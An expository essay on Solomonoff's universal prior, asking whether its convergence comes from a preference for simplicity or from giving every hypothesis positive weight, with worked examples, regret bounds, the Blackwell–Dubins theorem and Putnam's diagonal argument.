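# Simplicity priors and convergence: whether simplicity or guaranteed learning makes a universal prior useful

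## What a simplicity prior is, and two explanations of why it works

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to competing hypotheses before seeing any data. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis less probability the longer its description is in some chosen language. This is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts. The best-known simplicity prior is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It covers every pattern that a computer program could generate.

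Predictions from Solomonoff's prior provably converge to the correct probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. People in the field disagree about why. Many credit the prior's preference for short descriptions. But a very similar guarantee holds for any prior that gives every hypothesis in the class some positive weight, and if that positive weight explains the convergence, simplicity may have little to do with it.

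### Predicting one bit at a time

A predictor receives a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, assigns a probability to its being a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any inductive problem, including classification and weather forecasting, can be put in this form by coding the observations as a string of symbols.

A hypothesis here is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite sequence of bits. The empty sequence must get probability 1, and the probability of each sequence must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit continuations. Mathematicians call such a rule a measure. The hypothesis "all 1s" gives probability 1 to the sequences 1, 11, 111 and so on, and probability 0 to any sequence that contains a 0. The hypothesis "fair coin" gives every sequence of n bits the same probability, 2^(−n).

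The predictor uses Bayes' rule to revise its weights. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed sequence, then divides each product by their total so that the new weights sum to 1. That total, called the mixture, is the average of the probabilities the hypotheses gave to the sequence, weighted by the prior. The predictor can use the mixture to predict the next bit without choosing a single hypothesis. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the mixture's probability for the sequence with a 1 added, divided by its probability for the sequence so far.

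Most work in this area scores predictions by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, three bits if it was 1/8, and zero if it was 1. The losses over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

Suppose a predictor has three hypotheses, "all 1s", "alternating 1010..." and "fair coin", with prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and 1111 arrives. "All 1s" gave this sequence probability 1, so its prior weight times that probability is 1/2. "Alternating" gave it 0 and is ruled out. The coin gave it 1/16, so its product is 1/64. The mixture therefore gave 1111 a probability of 33/64, and "all 1s" now has probability 32/33. A predictor that started with 1/2 on the coin and 1/4 on each of the others would give "all 1s"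 a probability of 8/9 after the same four bits.

| 1s seen so far | Probability of "all 1s", starting from 1/2 | Total loss (bits) | Probability of "all 1s", starting from 1/4 | Total loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 0.19 | 1/3 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 0.83 | 2/3 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 32/33 | 0.96 | 8/9 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 128/129 | 0.99 | 32/33 | 1.96 |

Both predictors are learning, at different speeds. Each further 1 doubles the odds of "all 1s" against the coin. The predictor that favours the coin began with odds four times lower, so it trails by exactly two observations once "alternating" is ruled out, and never by more. Its total loss approaches two bits, and the other's approaches one. But a predictor that gave "all 1s" zero prior weight would assign the coin probability 1 after the sequence 11, and would lose a bit on every 1 from then on.

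The limits of one and two bits in the example follow from a general property of mixtures. A mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as each of them. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture therefore gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most −log₂ w bits. This excess is the mixture's regret against that hypothesis. For a weight of one in a million, the regret is at most 20 bits. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction* that the bound holds for every finite sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

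### Programs and their lengths

Solomonoff wanted to weigh all computable hypotheses. A function is computable if some program can calculate its values or, when they are real numbers, approximate them to any desired precision. The formal model of computation here is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and a fixed table of instructions, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone accepts, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the computable hypotheses include essentially every model found in science, because scientific models consist of precise rules.

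There are infinitely many programs, but one can list them, so one can also list the computable hypotheses. An endless list of positive weights can add up to 1, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do. Equal weights can't, since any fixed positive number, added to itself often enough, passes 1. So the weights in any prior over this class must shrink toward zero as the list goes on. This leaves open which hypotheses come early in the list.

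A simplicity prior puts short hypotheses early, so it needs a way to measure length. Given a code for any other Turing machine, followed by an input, a universal Turing machine returns what the other machine would have returned for that input. An ordinary computer running an interpreter for another programming language does the same. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes one fixed universal machine output it. A string of a thousand 9s has a low K because a short loop prints it, while a thousand digits chosen at random almost always need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Simple objects are generally rare. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* states that if all sequences of a given length are equally likely, a fixed description method has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening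 one by more than 20 bits. For a hypothesis, K is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. No program can compute K for every object, because a search for the shortest program runs into candidates that never halt, and there is no general way to recognise them.

K depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose a program of p bits produces some object on machine A, and an interpreter for A, written for machine B, takes c bits. Running the interpreter on B with the original program as its input produces the object from p + c bits. The complexity on B is thus at most c more than on A, and an interpreter for B, written for A, gives a similar bound in the other direction. The constant depends on the two machines and not on the object. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this notion of complexity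 independently in the mid-1960s. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) recounts that Solomonoff came to it from induction, Kolmogorov from information and Chaitin from randomness.

For any two fixed machines, the theorem guarantees that their measures of a sequence's complexity per bit converge as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg points out that once a sequence is fixed, someone can still choose two machines that disagree about its complexity by any amount. Such disagreements have a large effect on a prior, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If one machine needs a 100-bit interpreter to run the other's programs, the weights they give a hypothesis can differ by a factor of 2^100.

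### From code lengths to probabilities

The natural way to turn description lengths into probabilities is to give a hypothesis with a description of L bits the weight 2^(−L). This fails if every bit string can serve as a description. There are 2^n strings of length n, so each length would contribute a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.

The remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In Bédard's example, A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The stream 0111010110 can only be decoded as ADABC, and a reader knows each letter as soon as its last bit arrives, without any marks to separate the letters. The drawback is that a short codeword rules out many others. For example, once 0 stands for A, no other codeword can start with 0.

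Kraft's inequality, which *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits to L. G. Kraft, is that the sum of 2^(−L) over all the codewords in a prefix-free code is at most 1, where L is the length of each codeword. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The proof assigns each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions start with it, so 10 gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A codeword of length L gets an interval of length 2^(−L). Two intervals overlap only if one codeword begins the other, which can't happen in a prefix-free code, so the lengths of the intervals add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can assign intervals from left to right, the longest first, and read off a prefix-free code.

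So if the universal machine accepts only programs that form a prefix-free set, the weights 2^(−K) sum to at most 1, and they are a valid prior over the computable hypotheses. (Any shortfall from 1 does no harm, since dominance needs only that each weight be positive.)

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain (2026)* explains in its background section that any probability distribution also yields a prefix-free code, in which the length of each item's codeword is −log₂ of its probability, rounded up to a whole number of bits. For the three hypotheses, the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 give the codewords 0 for "all 1s", 10 for "alternating" and 11 for the coin. The weights of the predictor that favours the coin give the coin the short codeword instead. Both sets of weights are simplicity priors, each in its own language. Sterkenburg concludes that "simple" is relative to a way of measuring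 description length, just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. Anyone who wants simplicity to mean more than "whatever the prior favours" therefore needs a reason to privilege one language. To supply one, defenders of Solomonoff's prior appeal to universal machines and the invariance theorem.

### Two explanations

On one explanation, the prior works because simple hypotheses deserve more belief. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has put the watch forward. All of these hypotheses fit what the watch shows, and someone who gave them equal credit could not use the watch to tell the time. A reasoner needs grounds for preferring some hypotheses to others that fit equally well, and simplicity provides them. Similarly, 1111 fits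 both "all 1s" and "four 1s, then 0s for ever". *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* presents the theory in this spirit, as advice to weight hypotheses by their simplicity and then update by Bayes' rule.

A more ambitious version uses the convergence theorem as evidence for Occam's razor. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs it from the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favour continuations that make the whole sequence more compressible, and these predictors provably converge to the truth in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

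The other explanation is that the prior works because of its coverage. It includes every hypothesis in a very wide class, so learning succeeds whichever of them is true. Whatever weight the true hypothesis starts with, evidence shifts weight towards it or towards others that make the same predictions. Dominance is enough for this, and it requires only a positive weight. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes dominance as the central ingredient of the convergence proof and observes that both dominance and convergence carry over immediately to weighted sums over any countable class. Sterkenburg has developed this position into a case against the Occam reading.

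The two explanations lead to different predictions if the universal prior's weights are shuffled so that some long, contrived programs get large weights and some short ones get tiny weights, but none gets zero. The shuffled prior should still learn if coverage is what matters, but it should do badly if simplicity is what matters. Which happens depends on what one means by learning.

### What counts as success

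The weakest sense is convergence in the limit. With probability 1 under the true hypothesis, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, but there is no guarantee of how soon. Every prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class converges in this sense, including the scrambled prior.

A stronger requirement is that the total loss stay bounded, counting only loss beyond what the true hypothesis would itself incur, because even a perfect predictor loses a bit on every toss of a fair coin. The regret bound of −log₂ w meets this requirement. Rathmanner and Hutter give a companion result for the distance between predicted and true probabilities, measured by taking the square root of each probability and adding up the squared differences. Summed over all time, the expected distance is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w. An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite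 only if the terms shrink to zero, so the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. The scrambled prior also meets the requirement, because its bound is finite for every hypothesis, but the size of the bound now depends on the prior. Under the weights 2^(−K), the excess loss for a hypothesis with a 30-bit program is at most 30 bits, but after the shuffle the bound for the same hypothesis might be a million bits.

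A finite total loss also doesn't determine when the losses occur. Suppose a predictor gives weight 1/10 to "all 1s" and 9/10 to "a million 1s, then 0s for ever", and the truth is "all 1s". It predicts the first million bits perfectly. Then it gives the next 1 a probability of only 1/10, loses 3.3 bits, and never errs again. It converges with a small total loss, but nobody could have told from the first million bits that the mistake was still to come. Solomonoff's predictor is similar. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)*, it converges fast in that it makes few more errors in total than the true hypothesis would, but slowly in that its confidence in the right next bit can approach 1 more slowly than any computable function.

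Someone with limited data needs to know whether the error is low after a stated number of observations. A bound on the total error does not imply this, nor is it implied by it. For example, a guarantee that the expected error at step t is at most 1/t limits the expected error at step 1,000 to 0.001, although the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite. Sterkenburg places Solomonoff's theorem between results that do not give a rate of convergence and results that bound the error of each prediction.

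The prior weights matter most early in the sequence. In the three-hypothesis example, suppose we cut the weight of "all 1s" to 2^(−1000) and give the freed weight to the coin. If "all 1s" is true, the predictor still converges, and its total loss is at most 1,000 bits. But after 500 consecutive 1s it still gives the next bit very nearly even odds, and it will keep doing so until it has seen close to a thousand. Rathmanner and Hutter, who defend Solomonoff's prior, accept that the effect of any positive prior eventually fades and that the choice of prior can make a large difference over short runs.

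## 1962–1963: A proof that mixtures learn, and a proof that no program learns everything

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about how people with different priors come to agree. It implies that a mixture over any countable class learns whichever hypothesis in the class is true, and its proof does not use simplicity. A year later the philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Together the results show that a predictor can learn every computable pattern, but only if no program can calculate its predictions.

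### The merging theorem

Suppose two people watch the same endless sequence of observations and revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. One starts with the probability measure P and the other with Q. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem assumes only that every event with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, which is called absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. An event can concern a few bits, such as "the first three bits are 101", or the whole infinite sequence, such as "the share of 1s settles at 0.65". If the condition holds, then with probability 1 under Q the two people come to agree about the entire future. The largest difference between their probabilities, taken over all future events, shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

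The result becomes a theorem about learning if Q is the process that generates the data and P is the predictor. P must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under Q, but it can also give positive probability to any number of events that never happen. So a predictor can include far more hypotheses than it needs and still converge.

The QuantEcon lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by tracking the ratio of the probabilities that Q and P gave to the data so far. A shorter version of the argument is enough for a mixture that predicts one bit at a time. Let μ be the true measure, w its prior weight, and ξ the mixture. Let R be ξ's probability for the sequence so far, divided by μ's. R changes like the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at odds that are fair under μ. For example, if μ gives the next bit a 3/4 chance of being 1 and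 ξ gives it a 1/2 chance, a 1 multiplies R by 2/3 and a 0 multiplies it by 2. The average factor under μ is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2 = 1, so the gambler's money stays the same on average.

A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that a nonnegative quantity that never rises on average settles at some finite value with probability 1. By dominance, ξ gives every sequence at least w times the probability that μ gives it, so R never falls below w and must settle at a positive number. The factor that multiplies R at each step must then approach 1. That factor is ξ's probability for the bit that arrived divided by μ's, so the two probabilities converge. In the three-hypothesis example, with "all 1s" true and given a prior weight of 1/2, R falls from 1 to 33/64 after four 1s and approaches 1/2 in the limit.

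### Why any positive weights will do

The proof requires only that the weight w be positive. The full theorem, which covers the entire future, requires nothing more, because dominance holds for events as well as for finite sequences. Any event with positive probability under the truth therefore has positive probability under the mixture, which is all that absolute continuity requires. Sterkenburg uses this argument to prove convergence for every countable class and every choice of positive weights, then applies the result to the class of all computable measures. The weights 2^(−K) meet the condition, as does any reshuffling of them.

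The class must be countable for every hypothesis to have positive weight. QuantEcon illustrates this with two people who predict tosses of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One begins by giving heads a probability of about 0.11 and the other about 0.89. Each spreads a continuous prior over every bias between 0 and 1, so the exact value 0.65 has zero prior probability. Both therefore give probability zero to the share of heads settling at 0.65, which is certain under the true process, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply.

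Yet both people learn to predict the next toss, because the observed frequency soon outweighs their initial beliefs. In QuantEcon's simulation, their largest disagreement about any future event fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 tosses. Absolute continuity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good next-step predictions, and *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies a weaker kind of merging that doesn't require it. A mixture over a countable class avoids this difficulty if the true hypothesis is in the class. If "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" is one of the hypotheses, it has its own positive weight, and the original theorem applies.

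### The price of a small weight

The merging theorem gives no rate of convergence. The regret bound for mixtures, which follows from dominance, partly makes up for this. It is −log₂ w bits, where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. The bound is easiest to interpret when the true hypothesis is deterministic and gives each correct bit probability 1. Its own loss is then zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most −log₂ w. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less. If the true hypothesis has weight 2^(−20), this can happen at most 20 times in the whole infinite sequence. With weight 2^(−1,000,000), the limit is a million times. Dividing −log₂ w by the loss from a smaller error limits how often errors of at least that size can occur.

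| Probability given to the correct bit | Minimum loss each time (bits) | Maximum number of times, weight 2^(−20) | Maximum number of times, weight 2^(−1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or less | 1 | 20 | 1 million |
| 0.9 or less | 0.152 | 131 | about 6.6 million |
| 0.99 or less | 0.0145 | 1,379 | about 69 million |

Every entry is finite, and would be for any other threshold below 1, so the mixture's probability for the correct bit must approach 1 under either weight. This proves convergence for deterministic truths without Doob's theorem. The weights affect how many poor predictions the mixture can make, but not whether it converges.

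Suppose a mixture gives weight 2^(−20) to each of the 2^20 sequences that begin with some pattern of 20 bits and continue with 0s forever. It gives each of the first 20 bits a probability of exactly 1/2 and makes no errors after that. Its total log loss is therefore 20 bits, the most that a weight of 2^(−20) allows. No other predictor can guarantee a smaller loss on this class, because its probabilities for the 2^20 possible openings add up to 1, so at least one opening gets a probability of 2^(−20) or less.

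The number of hypotheses that can have a small regret bound is also limited. Because the weights sum to at most 1, at most 2^20 hypotheses (about a million) can have a weight of 2^(−20) or more. Giving some hypotheses more weight leaves less for the others, which raises their regret bounds. A defender of simplicity can therefore accept these proofs and still hold that short programs should get the high weights. That claim needs a separate argument, since the regret bound is the same for all hypotheses of equal weight.

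### Carnap's inductive logic

Putnam's proof came out of a dispute about another kind of prior. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 developing a new logic of induction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*. His *On Inductive Logic* separated two meanings of "probability" and called one of them degree of confirmation, a logical relation between two sentences, such as the evidence that every raven so far has had two wings and the hypothesis that the next one will. Carnap hoped to find rules that fix its numerical value, much as the rules of deductive logic fix whether one sentence follows from another.

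Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, restates Carnap's early system as a way to predict bits. The system first requires that the order of the observations make no difference, so 110, 101 and 011 are equally probable. Carnap then proposed giving the same probability to each possible number of 1s. Two observations can contain zero, one or two 1s, so each count gets 1/3. The sequences 00 and 11 therefore have probability 1/3 each, and 01 and 10 have 1/6 each. The first bit is a 1 with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and if it is, the second is a 1 with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In general, if k of the first t bits were 1s, the next is a 1 with probability (k + 1)/(t + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula from the classical theory of probability. After ninety-eight 1s in a row, it gives the next 1 a probability of 99/100.

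The hope was that symmetries in the language would single out one prior. But giving equal probability to every sequence of the same length looks at least as symmetrical, and a reasoner who does this always gives the next bit even odds. Carnap rejected this rule because it makes learning from experience impossible. In 1952 he placed it and Laplace's rule in a family with an adjustable number λ for the speed of learning, which symmetry does not determine. After k 1s in t bits, the next bit is a 1 with probability (k + λ/2)/(t + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and raising λ makes the reasoner slower to move away from one half.

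### Putnam's diagonal argument

Every rule in this family depends only on how many 1s there have been. Putnam thought this was far too little. He imagined a row of objects in which those at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists could discover and confirm such a law, so an adequate account of their reasoning must be able to do so too. Laplace's rule can't, because prime numbers become rarer along the row and the rule therefore gives red an ever smaller probability, even at prime positions.

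Carnap replied that his published systems did not assume any order among objects. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, considers this a weak defence, because Carnap himself planned to extend his logic to ordered objects. Even in that extension, Carnap wanted to count only laws in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. He said that no physicist would take a law about prime positions seriously. Putnam, by contrast, wanted a reasoner to detect any pattern that a program can generate.

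Putnam set two conditions for a predictor. On every computable sequence, its probability for the correct next bit must eventually rise above one half and stay there. It must also be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. (Putnam's own version of the second condition was weaker, requiring only that one can compute how long a favourable run of observations must be to push the probability above one half.) He then proved that no predictor can meet both conditions, by an argument that later authors have simplified.

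Any computable predictor p can be used to build an infinite sequence of bits. Before any data have arrived, p gives some probability that the first bit is a 1. If this is more than one half, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. In both cases, p gave the chosen bit a probability of at most one half. Each later bit is chosen by the same rule, after running p on the bits chosen so far.

Each step consists of running p's program and making one comparison, so the sequence is computable. But p gives each bit in the sequence a probability of at most one half, so it never learns the sequence. Since p could be any computable predictor, every computable predictor fails to learn at least one computable sequence.

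A program may be able to approximate p's probabilities without being able to determine whether one of them is exactly one half. It can instead calculate each probability to within 0.01 and compare the result with one half. The chosen bit then gets a probability of at most 0.51, so p still never learns.

Laplace's rule initially gives a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the construction makes the first bit 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the next bit is 0. The counts are now equal, and the probability returns to 1/2. Continuing this way produces 101010..., one of the simplest patterns. Laplace's rule loses at least one bit on every observation, while a hypothesis that predicts this alternating pattern loses nothing.

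A program that generates the sequence defeating a predictor p needs only p's program and a few further instructions, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the length of p's program by at most a constant. For example, if a 10,000-bit program predicts with a simplicity prior, weighting some hypotheses by their length, it never learns a certain sequence whose complexity is little more than 10,000 bits.

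The same reasoning shows that no method can always succeed by some other standards, such as calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The statistician Philip Dawid tentatively conjectured that a single method might be calibrated on every sequence. In 1985 David Oakes refuted this with a sequence built to oppose the forecasts, and Dawid concluded that there is no universal algorithm for induction.

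### Learning everything and being computable

Putnam's proof is consistent with the mistake bound. If the class contains every computable hypothesis, the mixture makes only finitely many bad predictions on any computable sequence, so it meets Putnam's first condition. It must therefore violate the second, so no program can calculate its predictions, whatever positive weights the mixture uses.

The obstacle is that no program can list the hypotheses. The list would have to include a program for every measure in the class, and no program that runs forever without giving an answer. If such a list could be computed, so could a mixture over it. The infinite number of terms wouldn't prevent this, because a program could add up the first thousand and ignore the rest, with an error no larger than the weight left over. Putnam's construction would then yield a computable sequence that the mixture never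 learns. But that sequence would also be on the list, with a positive weight, so the mistake bound would guarantee that the mixture learns it. This contradiction shows that no program can produce the list, even though the class is countable and a list exists in the mathematical sense.

Someone with a computable mixture over a smaller class can fix any particular failure by adding the sequence it failed to learn as a new hypothesis and taking a little weight from the others. The enlarged mixture is still computable and learns that sequence. But Putnam's construction also applies to the enlarged mixture and yields another sequence that it never learns.

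Putnam believed that scientists escape this limitation by inventing theories. In his alternative to Carnap's system, a reasoner keeps the hypotheses in the order in which people proposed them and predicts with the first one that the data have not refuted. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the reasoner eventually adopts it and never gives it up. Sterkenburg answers that this is no advantage over a mixture, which can also take in hypotheses as people propose them. And if one fixes in advance a computable procedure for proposing hypotheses, Putnam's construction produces a sequence that the procedure never proposes. The mixture can also make far fewer errors. Predicting with the first unrefuted hypothesis can produce one error for every false hypothesis ahead of the true one, which may be over a million errors in a list of 2^20. An equal-weight mixture over the same list assigns the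 correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times.

### Does the truth have to be computable?

The convergence proof assumes that the true process is one of the hypotheses. For the universal class, this means assuming that a program could calculate the probabilities with which nature produces the data. In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians" (quoted by Sterkenburg).

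The Church–Turing thesis doesn't answer this objection, because it concerns only what people can calculate. Whether every process in the world is computable is a question about physics. *Universal Prediction* cites the philosopher Colin Howson, who pointed out that ordinary mathematics handles uncountable sets of hypotheses, such as the possible biases of a coin. Almost all of these biases are incomputable, because there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1 and only countably many programs. Limiting the class to computable hypotheses leaves out things that could happen, and Sterkenburg finds little justification for doing so.

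For coins, the omission does limited damage. Laplace's rule is a computable measure, so the universal mixture contains it. After n tosses, the rule assigns the same probability to each of the n + 1 possible counts of heads and divides it equally among the sequences with that count. A coin of any bias also divides each count's probability equally, and no count can have a probability above 1. The coin's probability for the observed sequence is therefore at most n + 1 times the one from Laplace's rule. This means the rule's regret against the true coin is at most log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits after a million tosses. The mixture adds at most a constant for the weight of Laplace's rule. Its regret is no longer bounded, but its average excess loss per toss still goes to zero.

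Other incomputable processes produce sequences that no computable predictor learns. There are only countably many computable predictors, so one can list them and build a sequence bit by bit, returning to each predictor infinitely often and choosing a bit that makes it fail. According to Sterkenburg, Schervish extended this construction by using only every other bit to make the predictors fail and filling the remaining places from an arbitrary infinite sequence. There are uncountably many ways to fill these places, and so uncountably many sequences that no computable predictor learns. If nature follows one of them, the convergence theorem for the universal class does not guarantee learning.

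A natural response is to weaken the requirement that induction succeed everywhere. In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that it need only succeed wherever any method could. The regret bound allows a precise version of his idea, because it holds whatever the source of the data. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the next bit, so it is also a predictor. The mixture's total loss therefore never exceeds that of any computable predictor by more than a constant, which depends on that predictor's weight. On this reading, we have to assume that prediction methods are computable, but not that nature is. Schervish grants that assumption for statisticians.

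This is slightly weaker than what Reichenbach wanted. Suppose a predictor gives the correct bit at step t a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 1). It converges, but its total loss after t steps is log₂(t + 1) bits, which grows without limit. A mixture can predict fifty-fifty each time the number of observations doubles and still have bounded regret against this predictor, so bounded regret does not guarantee that the mixture converges. Sterkenburg therefore claims only that the mixture's total loss stays close to that of any rival, not that the mixture converges whenever a rival does.

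Putnam's proof creates a more serious difficulty about what counts as a method. If only computable predictors count, the mixture isn't a method, and nobody can use the predictor that has the guarantee. Computable approximations can be run, but they lose the guarantee for the full class. If the mixture counts anyway, it is hard to see why other incomputable predictors should not, and some of them do far better on particular sequences. Applying Putnam's construction to the mixture yields an incomputable sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step, while a predictor that assigns that sequence probability 1 loses nothing. Solomonoff avoided Putnam's result by widening the class to semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1 and which a program only has to approximate from below.

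## 1964–1978: Solomonoff's universal prior and its convergence theorem

Solomonoff's prior gives each sequence of bits the probability that a universal machine would print it when running a program chosen by coin tosses. He outlined the idea in 1960 and published it at length in 1964. In 1978 he proved that the prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. Program lengths define the prior, but the proof uses them only in its last line, to give the size of a finite bound.

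### The proposal of 1960

Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the idea of a universal prior to the University of Chicago, where Solomonoff studied physics in the late 1940s and attended Carnap's courses. He spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name, where he raised the problem of predicting how a sequence continues from its opening. The computer scientist John McCarthy asked whether, if a machine printed the opening and kept going, the rest of its output would be a reasonable prediction, but the participants did not pursue the idea.

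In a technical report of November 1960, Solomonoff proposed giving a sequence the probability 2^(−n), where n is the length of the shortest program that prints it on a general-purpose computer. This rule has several defects. The weights of all binary strings add up to infinity. Every probability is a power of two, so the rule can't give the next bit a 65% chance of being a 1. Many programs print the same sequence and then continue it differently, but the rule counts only the shortest, even if another is only one bit longer.

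At first, Solomonoff patched these defects one at a time. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) offered four models of induction. He thought the first was probably equivalent to the others but could not show it, and he acknowledged that he had few rigorous results. According to Gács and Vitányi, the work drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968.

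### Choosing a program by tossing a coin

The modern construction removes all these defects. It uses a machine with unlimited working memory that reads its input and writes its output in one direction only. The machine can't erase what it has printed, so a longer input can only extend the output. Fair coin tosses determine the input bits. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

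To calculate M(x), we collect every input that makes the machine print x, perhaps with more after it, and cut each input off at the bit that completes x. These are the minimal programs for x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). No minimal program is the beginning of another, so the same tosses can never produce two of them, and we can add their probabilities:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−L) over all minimal programs for x.

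A small, non-universal machine shows how this works. If the first input bit is 0, the machine copies the rest of the input to its output. If the input starts with 10, it prints 1s forever, and if it starts with 11, it prints 101010... forever. The minimal programs for 1111 are 10 and 01111, so M(1111) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. For 11111 they are 10 and 011111, so M(11111) = 1/4 + 1/64 = 17/64. After four 1s, the probability of another is therefore 17/64 divided by 9/32, which is 17/18.

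The mixture with weights of 1/2 for "fair coin", 1/4 for "all 1s" and 1/4 for "alternating" makes the same prediction. The copying program is the "fair coin" hypothesis, because its output is as random as its input. The opening bits of the input select a hypothesis, and any later bits supply its randomness. A program can also use fair tosses to produce other probabilities. To print a 1 with probability 0.65, it can read the tosses as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, stop once the digits determine whether the number is below 0.65, and print a 1 if it is. This takes an average of two tosses per printed bit.

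For every machine T, there is an input of some r bits that makes the universal machine imitate T. The tosses begin with those r bits with probability 2^(−r), and the output then has the same probabilities as T's. M(x) is therefore at least 2^(−r) times the probability that T prints x, which is again dominance, with weight 2^(−r).

Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution to M. Suppose a 50-bit program prints 1s forever and a 10-bit instruction starts the copying program. For a run of n 1s, the 50-bit program contributes 2^(−50) and the copying program contributes 2^(−(10 + n)), since its input must include every bit of the run. The copying program contributes more until the run reaches 40 bits. Each further 1 halves its contribution, so after a thousand 1s it contributes 2^960 times less than the 50-bit program.

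Gács and Vitányi give an inequality that limits how much the many longer programs for x can add to the contribution of the shortest. If the shortest program has L bits, all the programs for x together contribute at most about L² times as much as the shortest alone. For a 1,000-bit program this is a factor of a million, equivalent to shortening the program by 20 bits.

### Occam, Epicurus and Laplace

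As Rathmanner and Hutter recount, Epicurus advised in about 300 BC keeping every theory consistent with the observations. Occam's razor, in its strict form, tells us to discard all but the simplest of those theories, so nobody can follow both rules strictly. Solomonoff's prior M combines them by including every program whose output begins with the data, as Epicurus would advise, and giving shorter programs more weight, in line with Occam's preference for simplicity.

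In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) presents the prior as a union of these two principles. The 1960 report was less explicit. Gács and Vitányi describe it as an attempt to combine Occam's razor with Bayesian statistics, made without reference to earlier work on either. They also find a version of Laplace's principle of indifference in the theory. This is the rule that alternatives deserve equal probability if no information favours one of them. A fair coin gives all programs of the same length the same probability.

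This kind of indifference seems to produce Occam's razor without assuming it. A particular 10-bit program gets more weight than a particular 20-bit one only because about a thousand times as many sequences of coin tosses begin with it. But the argument takes the programming language as given. Someone has to choose the machine, and that choice determines which hypotheses have 10-bit programs.

Hutter warns against Solomonoff's first proposal, to predict from shortest descriptions alone, even though 2^(−K(x)) is close to M(x). The convergence proof requires that the probabilities of a sequence's continuations never add up to more than the probability of the sequence itself, and that conditional probabilities multiply exactly. 2^(−K(x)) lacks both properties, which M has, so the theorem doesn't cover a predictor that uses Occam's razor without Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis consistent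 with the data.

### Levin's repair

No program can list the computable measures, but in work published in 1970 Leonid Levin found a slightly wider class that a program can list. He relaxed the definition of a measure so that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than the probability of x, and the empty sequence may have probability less than 1. The result is called a semimeasure. A program only has to produce lower bounds that keep rising towards these probabilities, without showing how close the bounds are. This makes the semimeasure lower semicomputable.

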